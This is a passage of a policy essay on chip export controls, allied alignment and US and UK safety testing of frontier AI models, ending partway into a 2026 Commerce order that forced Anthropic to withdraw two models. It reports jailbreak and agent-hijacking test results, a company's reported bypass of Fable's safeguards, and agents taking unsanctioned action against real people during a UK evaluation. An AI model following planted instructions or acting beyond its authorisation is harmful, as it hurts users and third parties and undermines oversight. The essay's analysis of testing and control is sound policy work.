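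| Taiwan | Yes, including 12 categories of equipment for China | Yes, but less broadly than Washington | WMD | None under export law | No |

The European Union (EU) can't fill these gaps for its members. It can require them to demand licences for listed goods, but a national government may then approve every application. The EU does not process applications or prosecute offenders. It can target a particular country or company through sanctions, which need the agreement of every member state.

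The gap in services is narrower than the table suggests. The Dutch government has allegedly declined to renew a licence that let ASML maintain machines in China and supply spare parts, although it has no general legal power to stop people from helping a Chinese chip factory. It could probably do this because repairs often require parts, software or technical data that a government can put on an export control list. American law goes further and can forbid an engineer to help even when no listed item changes hands.

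CSIS attributes the allies' slowness only partly to law. The Netherlands and Japan acted in 2023 under powers they already had. South Korea changed its law in August 2024 so that it could adopt controls agreed by a smaller group of countries, but it had not used that power on advanced chip technology when the survey appeared. Taiwan and South Korea also protect their chip industries through other laws, such as rules on trade secrets and investment.

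China has given itself most of the powers that America's allies lack, including controls on foreign-made goods and on any end use that might endanger its "national interests". In 2026 it added decrees that threaten heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to obey foreign sanctions, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). A company in an allied country may therefore have to break either American or Chinese rules.

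### The arrangement of 2023

The United States had already persuaded the Netherlands to restrict exports of the most advanced machines. In 2019 the first Trump administration reportedly showed Dutch leaders classified intelligence about what China might do with the machines, and the Dutch government blocked ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to a Chinese customer at the last minute. An internal Dutch defence ministry memo concluded in 2020 that further exports of advanced chip technology would make it more likely that a NATO country would one day face advanced weapons.

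The United States acted alone in October 2022 when it restricted exports of a much wider range of chipmaking equipment. Early in 2023 it reached an agreement with the Netherlands and Japan, but the three governments never published it. Both allies announced new licence requirements in March. Japan's covered 23 types of equipment and took effect in July. The Dutch requirements covered ASML's NXT:2000 series and more advanced DUV machines, and took effect in September.

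Kevin Wolf, a former US export control official, told the Senate that the deal with the Netherlands and Japan did not stop their citizens from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips. It also did not blacklist Chinese companies or restrict supplies to those trying to build their own chipmaking machines. Both allies insisted that their rules applied to every country. American officials refused licences for China by default, whereas Japan reportedly did not.

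The delay gave Chinese companies time to stock up. Their imports of chipmaking equipment rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5 billion in the same months of 2023, mostly from the Netherlands and Japan, according to a Financial Times analysis of Chinese customs data cited by CSIS. Some of that increase might have happened anyway, because China was building factories, but buyers also had good reason to hurry.

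### Older machines

In October 2023 the United States imposed its own controls on two older models of ASML's chipmaking machines, the 1970i and the 1980i, on the grounds that they contained some American parts. Dutch MPs asked what this meant for their country's sovereignty, and ASML struggled to get licences from two governments at once.

The Dutch government settled the quarrel in September 2024 by adopting the American wording and issuing ASML's licences itself, according to tportal's *Nizozemska od SAD-a preuzima kontrolu izvoza strojeva za proizvodnju čipova*, a Croatian report based on Reuters. Chinese customers faced much the same restriction as before. The Dutch extended their controls again on 1 April 2025, to measuring and inspection equipment, again closely following American policy, according to Tom's Hardware's *Netherlands tightens export controls on sanctioned semiconductor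 equipment*.

Washington tried a similar approach with South Korea. Its December 2024 rules covered Korean chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory even when shipped from Korea, because American officials judged that Seoul had no equivalent controls. South Korea could be exempted if it adopted such controls. Germany tightened its controls partly by its own choice. It was reluctant when American officials asked it in early 2024 to stop shipments to China of the Zeiss optical parts that ASML uses in its EUV machines. But that July it added wafer inspection and dry etching equipment to its national control list.

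### What the controls cost

China's share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15 per cent in 2022 to 40 per cent in 2024, as Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* reports. Partial controls initially helped ASML's business because Chinese factories rushed to buy everything still on sale. The share then fell. China accounted for 29.1 per cent of ASML's total net sales in 2025, and the company expects about 20 per cent in 2026, according to Zhang's *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (2026).

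Japan has at least as much to lose as the Netherlands. About half of its chipmaking equipment sales went to China in the first three quarters of 2024. Tokyo Electron, Japan's leading supplier, and Applied Materials in the United States both depend on China for a larger share of their revenue than the Dutch firm ASML does. American toolmakers therefore share the burden with allies, and they complain that foreign competitors have kept business that American law forced them to give up.

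### The MATCH Act

A bill before Congress would try to end that difference. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, which members of both parties introduced in April 2026, would ban exports of DUV immersion machines to anyone in China. Officials would also, by default, refuse licences to sell equipment to the Chinese chip companies SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Hua Hong and Huawei, or to maintain the machines they already have, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. Allies would get 150 days, extendable by 90, to adopt equivalent rules. After that, Washington would apply its own rules to their companies.

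Supporters have good reason to target these machines for controls. Chinese companies bought more than $13 billion of DUV equipment between 2024 and early 2026, and SMIC uses it to make Huawei's AI processors. Industry insiders estimate that about 40 per cent of chips made this way are usable, compared with the usual 80 per cent, so each usable chip takes roughly twice as much silicon. Chinese demand for Nvidia's workstation cards suggests that factory output limits Huawei's sales. If so, a control on machines should hold China back more than another control on chips.

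Restricting maintenance may matter more than restricting new sales. According to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), the memory chip makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough machines for three years of expansion, but yields at Chinese factories would start to fall within 12 to 18 months without ASML's engineers. Opponents of a servicing ban reply that Chinese companies could hire ASML's local staff and take the machines apart to copy them. Chinese suppliers have already raised their share of the country's market for chipmaking tools from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. Both sides may be right, since a ban could hurt Chinese factories for several years and still leave China with a stronger equipment industry.

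Roger Dassen, ASML's chief financial officer, said a full servicing ban could cut the company's revenue by 14 to 15 per cent. That would be about €4.7 billion, based on 2025 revenue of €32.7 billion. The usual estimate of ASML's servicing revenue in China is only $1 billion to $1.5 billion, so his figure probably includes lost machine sales. ASML has an interest in giving a high figure, but the upper estimate of $9 billion for all its Chinese sales at risk is consistent with its published accounts.

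The Dutch government formally rejected the bill in November, calling its reach into Dutch companies "unacceptable". Tom Berendsen, the foreign minister, told reporters in Beijing on 25 November that his government was focused on stopping it. This opposition may have come too late. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, became the last of the key lawmakers to agree to include the bill in the annual defence package. Congress has passed that package every year for half a century, but it had not yet voted on this one.

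If the bill became law at the end of December, the allies' 150 days would run out at the end of May 2027, or in late August with the extension. Until then, Chinese companies could buy machines and spare parts, much as they did in 2023, unless the Dutch and Japanese governments refused licences.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration tried a broader way of organising allies in its last days in office. The AI Diffusion Rule, published in January 2025, required a licence to send advanced AI chips almost anywhere in the world and then treated countries in three ways:

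| Group | Members | Access to advanced chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Favoured | 18 allies and partners | Generally unrestricted |
| Middle | Most other countries | Licences up to a limit for each country |
| Embargoed | About 25 destinations, including China and Russia | Effectively none |

Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* counts 19 favoured destinations, probably because it includes the United States. Data-centre operators could apply for a trusted status that let them buy chips more easily. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, the rule still limited how many chips operators with national status could receive in each country and where operators with global status could place their computing power.

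The rule also created the first American export control on model weights. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting every addition and multiplication, but exempted those with open weights. An H100 chip can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so 100,000 of them running at 40 per cent of that speed would reach the threshold in about 29 days. The control was therefore aimed at the largest training runs.

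Allies objected even though many were in the top group. That group included Germany and the Netherlands but left out Poland and most other EU members, which was awkward because the EU has a single market. Two vice-presidents of the European Commission said Europe should be able to buy American chips without limits because it was an economic opportunity and "not a security risk". Nvidia and AMD, which wanted to sell more chips, warned that countries in the middle group would turn to China. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, told the Senate that the rule had sent 120 nations a message that they could not necessarily count on American AI, according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. Microsoft builds data centres in many of those countries. But some AI companies supported the rule.

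On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS complained that the rule was excessive regulation and caused friction with countries it had reduced to "second-tier" status (Swanson 2025, *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule, Issues Targeted Guidance*). The rule remained in place for another eighteen months, until BIS formally rescinded it in the November 2026 rule on offshore computing.

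The Diffusion Rule let close allies buy chips more freely than other countries could. But the US government alone decided which group each country belonged to, and every government could see where it ranked. A country in the middle group had little reason to tighten its own controls unless doing so would clearly move it into a higher group.

### Pax Silica

The Trump administration's grouping, Pax Silica, has no such ranking and far fewer rules. The United States launched it in December 2025 with Britain, Japan, South Korea, Israel, Singapore and Australia, according to infoLibre's *La Unión Europea se une a la Pax Silica*, a critical article from Spain. Its founding text is a short declaration in which trusted partners promise to strengthen AI supply chains, from raw materials to chips, and to coordinate better. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who devised it, argued that existing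 groups such as the G7 and the G20 were poorly suited to running an AI economy.

The EU signed the declaration to join Pax Silica on 23 June 2026, together with the Netherlands, Germany and Greece, according to XYZ's *UE podpisała deklarację w sprawie przystąpienia do amerykańskiej inicjatywy Pax Silica*. The signing came eleven days after the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic. Other members include India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, and Helberg expected Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan and Panama to bring the total to 24 that week. Membership reflects minerals, money and factories more than democracy, so Pax Silica is a poor match for the coalition Amodei wants.

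The European Commission confirmed that the declaration is a political statement without legal force, according to a Euronews report cited by Tao (2026) in *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence*, an article for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. French critics nevertheless called the declaration an attempt to "colonize Europe". They may be right that membership will make it harder to favour European suppliers, but the declaration cannot force a government to buy American chips or refuse a Chinese customer.

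Later events showed that Pax Silica does little to bind the United States or its partners. The Netherlands joined in June and rejected the MATCH Act in November. Singapore was a founding member, and eleven months later Washington named it as a country with a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Pax Silica may still be useful for finding investors or sharing information about shortages. Unlike COCOM, however, it has no common control list, and no member can block another's sale.

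### How the five named countries responded

BIS's November rule singled out Singapore and four other countries. The day after its release, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that his country does not enforce other countries' export controls but would help American officials check how companies in Singapore use their chips. Singapore's digital minister met the head of BIS, and they agreed to work on continued access for trusted users, according to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*.

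Those checks will miss most of the trade. Singapore accounted for 22 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in 2025 figures, but only 1 per cent of the chips were in use there. Wong said that sellers shipped most of the rest straight to other countries. His government can inspect local data centres, but it cannot easily track servers that never enter the country. American cooperation has also been poor. Head Topics' *Singapore Assesses Impact of New US AI Chip Export Rules* reports that, according to Singapore's home affairs ministry, the US Justice Department and the FBI did little to help its investigation of Megaspeed despite repeated requests.

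Johari Abdul Ghani, Malaysia's trade minister, said data-centre operators should comply with the rule, though he was unsure how it would affect their financing. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021. Shares in two Malaysian companies exposed to the industry, MN Holdings and Critical Holdings, fell by almost 20 per cent the day after the announcement, according to IBTimes UK's *China Threatens Retaliation*. Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil appear to have said little publicly in the first weeks.

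None of the five countries seems to have openly refused to cooperate, and all have a strong incentive to help. Asianet Newsable's *US Imposes New Restrictions on AI Chip Exports to Five Key Countries* notes that when BIS reviews a licence, it will consider how effective the country's own export controls are and how well its officials work with BIS. A government that helps can therefore hope for faster approvals. But even if a country cooperates fully, its companies will have to wait for licences that their American competitors do not need. In *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions*, Matthias Hendrichs, who advises AI companies in Singapore, told CNA that he expected months of delays for new projects by companies with Chinese links. He also named research institutes and sovereign AI projects among those affected.

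### Paying allies for their losses

Park (2026) argues in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* that the United States should acknowledge and offset these uneven costs. Otherwise, he thinks, allies whose companies depend on Chinese customers will not keep up their controls for long. He adds that Washington weakens its case when officials disagree in public over whether Nvidia may sell to China.

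The United States could afford to compensate allied companies for lost Chinese sales, but the spending would be awkward to justify. If ASML lost all $9 billion of its Chinese sales, and a third of that would have been profit, full compensation would cost about $3 billion a year, before any payments to Japanese or Korean companies. The 25 per cent tariff on licensed H200s would be an unreliable source of funds. It would raise roughly $600 million on the $2.4 billion of these chips that Nvidia sold in the quarter to October 2026, but Nvidia has since stopped selling them. Congress would therefore have to appropriate money for some of the most profitable companies in Europe and Asia, which would have reason to exaggerate their losses. A fair scheme would have to deduct what they earned by selling the machines to other customers instead.

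Washington could also offer non-cash compensation, such as guaranteed orders from new American chip factories or firm promises of access to chips and models. Such promises have been less credible since June 2026, when the letter to Anthropic cut off allies without warning. Neither cash nor orders would fully protect a country against Chinese retaliation, such as new limits on exports of critical raw materials, unless Washington also agreed to share the resulting losses.

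Compensation would probably help most in Japan and South Korea, where officials and companies have worried mainly about lost trade and Chinese retaliation. It would address only part of the Dutch complaint, because The Hague has repeatedly accepted restrictions that cost ASML business and objects most strongly when Washington decides for it. The September 2024 settlement met that objection by leaving the licensing to the Dutch, and the United States gave up almost nothing because it still got the restriction it wanted. The MATCH Act offers a similar choice, but it sets a deadline, and Congress has already written the list of banned customers.

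## Whether safety testing and industrial policy support each other

An ally that gives up sales to China, or builds its public services on American models, relies on the US government's judgement of which technology is dangerous. Much of that judgement is supposed to come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department. The same department licenses chip exports and helps American companies find foreign buyers, so Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick oversees both the testing and the promotion of American AI.

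Supporters of American leadership expect security tests to win buyers' trust. Early access could add to the benefit, because testers who see a model before its release can warn the owners of vulnerable software in time for them to repair it. Tests of Chinese models may also uncover faults that deter buyers.

But officials may hesitate to publish a bad result for an American model that their own department is trying to sell. Testing can also delay a developer's revenue. And a developer that discloses a dangerous ability gives the government grounds to restrict the model, which is a reason not to search thoroughly for such abilities.

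### What CAISI does

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement. When it was renamed in June 2025, Lutnick presented the change as a break with regulation "used under the guise of national security", but it has continued to test frontier models for dangers in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

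CAISI cannot compel a company to hand over a model, so it relies on agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first ones in 2024. In the spring of 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI signed too, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated theirs to fit the AI Action Plan. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. NewsGhana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch* reports that developers often supply a version with weakened safeguards or none, and that specialists from other agencies can take part in the evaluations.

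Testers remove a model's safeguards to see what it could do for someone who got past them. They give it tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, and count how many it completes. They test the safeguards by leaving them on and counting how many harmful requests the model refuses. Neither count measures how much the model would help a criminal, who might have managed with a search engine. Measuring that help, which specialists call uplift, requires comparing people who have the model with people who do not. The methods are still unsettled, and NIST released draft guidance on them, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), for public comment on 24 November.

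Some of the tests come from companies. In October Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark of the chemical risks from AI models, made in partnership with CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Scale sells data and testing services to AI developers, and Meta bought 49 per cent of it in 2025. A company with close ties to one developer has therefore helped to design a test that the government may use on every developer's models.

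CAISI is badly equipped for its responsibilities. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to an Associated Press story that HeadTopics reposted as *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, lost the director's job in April after four days, reportedly because White House officials worried about his ties to Anthropic. His successor resigned within months, and the head of NIST has been standing in since. In the autumn the administration renamed the office again, this time to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

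Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics fear that political appointees could now soften or bury findings to please the industry. Others hope that being closer to the president will bring the centre more money.

By August, CAISI had also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular models performed, and members of Congress were asking why. It has since published the uplift guidance and DualChem, but both are testing methods, and neither gives foreign buyers an assessment of any American product.

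### The DeepSeek evaluation

The AI Action Plan directed CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models, and CAISI released one on DeepSeek on 30 September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the testers compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. They used 19 benchmarks, including private ones that CAISI had built with universities and other agencies.

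| What CAISI measured | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Answers to overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak | R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent, American models with 8 per cent |
| Agent hijacking | R1-0528 was 12 times as likely as American frontier models to follow planted malicious instructions |
| Software engineering and cyber tasks | The best American model solved over 20 per cent more than the best DeepSeek model |
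| Cost of similar performance | One American model cost 35 per cent less than the best DeepSeek model |
| Inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives | DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many as the American ones |

A jailbreak is a way of phrasing a request so that a model complies despite being trained to refuse. In agent hijacking, an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent reads while working for someone else. In CAISI's simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords. CAISI chose R1-0528 for the first two comparisons because it was DeepSeek's most secure model, so the choice of a weak model does not explain the gap.

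CAISI ran downloaded DeepSeek weights on its own machines, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, so it did not test any filters that DeepSeek adds to its online service. Outsiders normally reach closed American models through the developer's servers, which may have such filters. Part of the gap between 94 and 8 per cent could therefore come from those filters rather than from the models themselves.

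The bare model is the right thing to test when a company downloads DeepSeek's weights and builds on them. The resulting figure matters less for a determined criminal, who can download the same weights and train the refusals away instead of using a jailbreak.

Two of the other results are weaker. The cost comparison uses only one American model, GPT-5-mini, as Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) notes, so it does not show that American models are cheaper in general. The test of political narratives checked for the Chinese government's distortions, and NIST mentions no equivalent test for the US government's.

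These objections don't change the main finding that anyone who built a product on DeepSeek's models had to add their own protection. Lutnick claimed much more, saying that "American AI dominates" and that DeepSeek's weakness showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI had tested one Chinese company, but "foreign" also covers French and Canadian developers that compete with American ones. An allied government could reasonably suspect that the whole report was meant to promote American AI.

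CAISI's other work offers some reassurance. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, the office judged the model, released in November 2025, to be the most capable yet from a Chinese developer, though still behind the leading American models. An office interested only in promoting American AI would have had little reason to publish evidence of Chinese progress.

There is little sign that the warnings changed what people bought. Downloads of DeepSeek's models had already risen by nearly 1,000 per cent between January 2025 and the evaluation. Chinese open-weight models still had a large share of business use on OpenRouter in 2026, by the estimate mentioned earlier. The share might have been higher without the evaluation, but many customers evidently cared more about price than about the warnings.

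### The Kimi K3 assessment

NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives more detail on the two joint tests mentioned earlier. The test on browser flaws, ExploitBench, is a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University that gives credit for each stage toward a working attack. The simulated break-in, "The Last Ones", involves about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

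| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2, the best earlier open-weight model | Leading American models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Flaws fully exploited, out of 41 | 0 | Not stated | 20 on average |
| Average step reached, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Complete break-ins, out of 10 attempts | 1 | Not stated | 6 and 7 for the best two |

The American average of 76 per cent comes from ThreatCluster's *Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*, a summary of a newspaper article, and the other figures come from the institutes.

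The difference between 0 and 20 flaws is too large to be luck. The break-in results are less certain because ten attempts is a small sample. A model that succeeds a third of the time would still have about a 10 per cent chance of succeeding at most once in ten attempts. The average numbers of steps completed are also hard to compare because, as TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* explains, later steps require longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge. A real network would be harder for all the models, because the simulated one had no defenders, a deliberate way in and no penalty for setting off alarms.

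The institutes also placed models on a single scale of cyber ability, on which a gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. A model with a 50 per cent chance of solving a task (odds of 1 to 1) would have a 91 per cent chance (10 to 1) after gaining 400 points. Kimi K3's place on the scale has a wide margin of error because the estimate is based on ExploitBench alone.

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, whereas the American models ran with theirs switched off. Someone with an ordinary customer account might therefore get more help from Kimi K3 than from the American models, but the tests did not measure that.

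American officials can cite these scores both as evidence of a lead in cyber capability and as a reason to restrict American models. Mythos alarmed them because it could turn half of a set of browser flaws into full attacks.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, may explain the gap. This would make sense if publicly available American models refuse most requests to write attacks, because a company copying their answers would then collect few examples of attacks. Safeguards would then protect the American lead as well as the public. But the scores would also fit simpler explanations, such as Moonshot having less compute.

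### The order of 2 June

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, about two months after Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown flaws in operating systems and browsers. The text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to set up the following process:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, and other agencies develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities. The NSA's director decides which models are "covered frontier models".
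2. A developer may ask whether a model it is building falls into that category.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government together select the partners that get early access.

All of this is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence or advance approval. The 30 days come before release to trusted partners, so the public may have to wait longer.

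The case for early access is strongest in cyberdefence. The order directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse to confirm software flaws and decide which to repair first. It also directed officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain defensive tools, including frontier models where appropriate. On the day of the order, Anthropic expanded access to Mythos from roughly 50 organisations to 200, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*. Such a release both protects important systems and wins the developer customers.

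An early draft of the order set the review at 90 days, which is between three-eighths and three-quarters of a lead of four to eight months in model capability. Thirty days is between an eighth and a quarter of that lead. A 30-day review should reduce the lead by less than this, because a developer can use the month for its own tests and preparations, and rivals cannot start distilling a model until they have access to it.

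The review covers only cyber abilities, so the ability to help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify a model for review. The NSA makes the decisions, and CAISI's parent, NIST, only advises. In *Locked Down*, Leicht sees a broader shift of control over AI policy from technology entrepreneurs to intelligence agencies.

The order does not say how the government should choose trusted partners. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that this could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration (Tom's Hardware, *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*). In March, for example, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to relax its limits on autonomous weapons.

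### The unpublished framework

The agencies met their 1 August deadline, but the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The text was still secret in mid-October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question matters a great deal to UK AISI, which needs access to American models to test them before release.

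The framework's secrecy also favours large companies, because those that have read it can plan their releases around rules that smaller competitors have to guess. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the government largely left open-source developers out of its preview. A coalition of groups from the left and right wants the framework published.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. The best evidence comes from the weeks before the framework existed. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic its letter after officials failed to persuade the company to pause a release, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. Two weeks later OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the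 administration, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that such moves could slow American companies and help their Chinese rivals abroad. Neither case shows how the framework works, but developers will remember both when deciding whether to volunteer.

Secrecy also removes most of a test's commercial value, because a German hospital, for example, learns nothing from a model's result on a classified benchmark. Officials have good reason to hide the test tasks, since developers could train on them and attackers could learn from them, but they could still publish the rules and say which models had been tested.

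### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and six companies (Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, the owner of xAI) signed a one-page accord. Each company promised to monitor its models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and to prevent them from breaking into other systems, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Each also promised an internal team to check these controls, an external auditor and oversight by its board. Trump called the arrangement corporate "self-policing". Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign.

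The accord had no timetable until the signatories met officials on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the agreed dates. The companies are to form the internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December. They have until 31 January 2027 to adopt minimum standards for their controls, and aim to have independent board committees review compliance by then. The auditors may therefore start work a month before there are minimum standards to audit against.

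Each company will also choose and pay its own auditor. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), published the day before the signing, objects that safety claims about AI still rest on tests that companies run themselves or buy from assessors they select. The federation, a policy research group, wants a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators. Financial auditors also work for the companies they audit, but the law sets accounting standards and punishes false accounts, while the accord has no such legal backing.

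The Super Intelligence Force is responsible for following it up. Trump created this group of officials on 4 October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), but Clayton calls it the "cop on the beat" and says it is considering compulsory incident reports, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). As an example, he cited Anthropic agents that submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests. The force's recommendations are due around 1 February 2027. If they include compulsory reporting, Congress will probably have to pass a law.

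### Europe's powers and Britain's tests

The EU already has such a law, the AI Act, which has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. The strictest apply to developers of models with "systemic risk", who must test their models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the weights. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. At the speed assumed earlier, 100,000 H100s would perform that many operations in about three days.

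The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

| | United States | European Union | Britain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basis for testing | Agreements, an executive order and the accord | The AI Act | Agreements |
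| Can officials insist on testing a model? | No | Yes, if the developer sells it in the EU | No |
| Can they take it off the market for safety reasons? | Not through the testing framework, though export controls can block foreign access | Yes | Not through UK AISI |

The EU's powers also have gaps. Developers do not need the Commission's approval before releasing a model, and the Act gives officials little authority over a model that a company keeps out of Europe. In July the Commission was still asking Anthropic for access to Mythos. The enforcement powers were only four months old in early December, too new to have a useful record.

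UK AISI has no legal power over developers, but it has more money than CAISI and publishes more of its work. It tests Chinese open-weight models on cyber tasks at four levels of difficulty and in simulated networks (UK AISI). In 2026 it also disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during one of its routine cyber evaluations (UK AISI). The incident shows that testing can itself be dangerous. The disclosure also makes the institute's other reports more credible, because an agency mainly concerned with its image would have tried to keep the incident quiet.

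Britain has less reason than the United States to use safety tests as advertising, since its own companies sell hardly any frontier models. The week after Kimi K3 came out, Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) criticised Washington and Beijing for arguing about whose models others should use, when what a model had done was more important. But Britain wants investment from American developers, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so UK AISI also faces commercial pressure.

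### What the network of institutes has produced

The American and British institutes also belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which, like them, has dropped "safety" from its name. The network has published a list of key practices and open questions on measuring AI, according to NIST, and its members met in Seoul in July 2026 to work further on the list.

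The network's guidance covers how to test models, but the network has not set a common standard that a model must meet before release. If its members accepted one another's results, a developer could have a model tested once and use the result in every member country, much as drug regulators sometimes rely on each other's inspections. Testing would then make exports easier in a way that American tests alone cannot. The joint report on Kimi K3 shows that two members can already jointly publish a result within a week of a model's announcement.

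### Whether the United States leads in safety practice

The American government can probably examine more advanced models before their public release than any other government. The leading developers are American, and five of them have agreed to let CAISI test unreleased models. The NSA can add classified knowledge of how real attackers work. The government's early-access programme is also the most direct attempt to give defenders a head start.

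The United States does not lead by other measures. UK AISI has about eight times CAISI's budget and publishes more results, and only the EU has a law that lets officials insist on testing a model and then withdraw it. American companies do much of the world's safety testing themselves, but outsiders often have to trust the results they report.

Washington also wants other countries to adopt its way of governing AI. They can read the EU's law and study UK AISI's published tests, but they cannot copy an American framework that remains secret. Washington would lose little by publishing it. Allies would find CAISI's warnings about Chinese models more convincing if it also published its results for American models, including unfavorable results, though doing so could reduce American companies' sales.

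## The June 2026 order against two Anthropic models

Ten days after Trump ordered a voluntary testing process on 2 June 2026, his administration turned to export law instead. A letter from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to shut down its two most capable models worldwide for more than two weeks. The letter's wording is much better established than the reasons for it. Commerce never officially released the letter, but Bloomberg published it on 16 June, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*.

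### From a limited release to a shutdown

In April Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a small group of companies and institutions, because it thought the model's ability to find software flaws made wider release too risky. Members of the arrangement, which Anthropic called Project Glasswing, use the model to repair weaknesses in important software before attackers have a similar tool. By early June the members included Apple, Google, Cisco, Nvidia and Microsoft, according to Wingrove and Metz's *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (2026).

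On 9 June Anthropic released a newer model in two versions, Mythos 5 for a small number of Glasswing members and Fable 5 for the public. Fable has much stronger safeguards and redirects certain questions, including some about cybersecurity and biology, to an older model, Opus 4.8.

Most of what the public knows about the next three days comes from unnamed officials and people close to the company. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that on the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon told officials it had found a way around the safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials, who spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. According to a source at Anthropic, the government called at 1 pm and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. Amazon's interests are mixed, because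 it is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, but also develops its own models.

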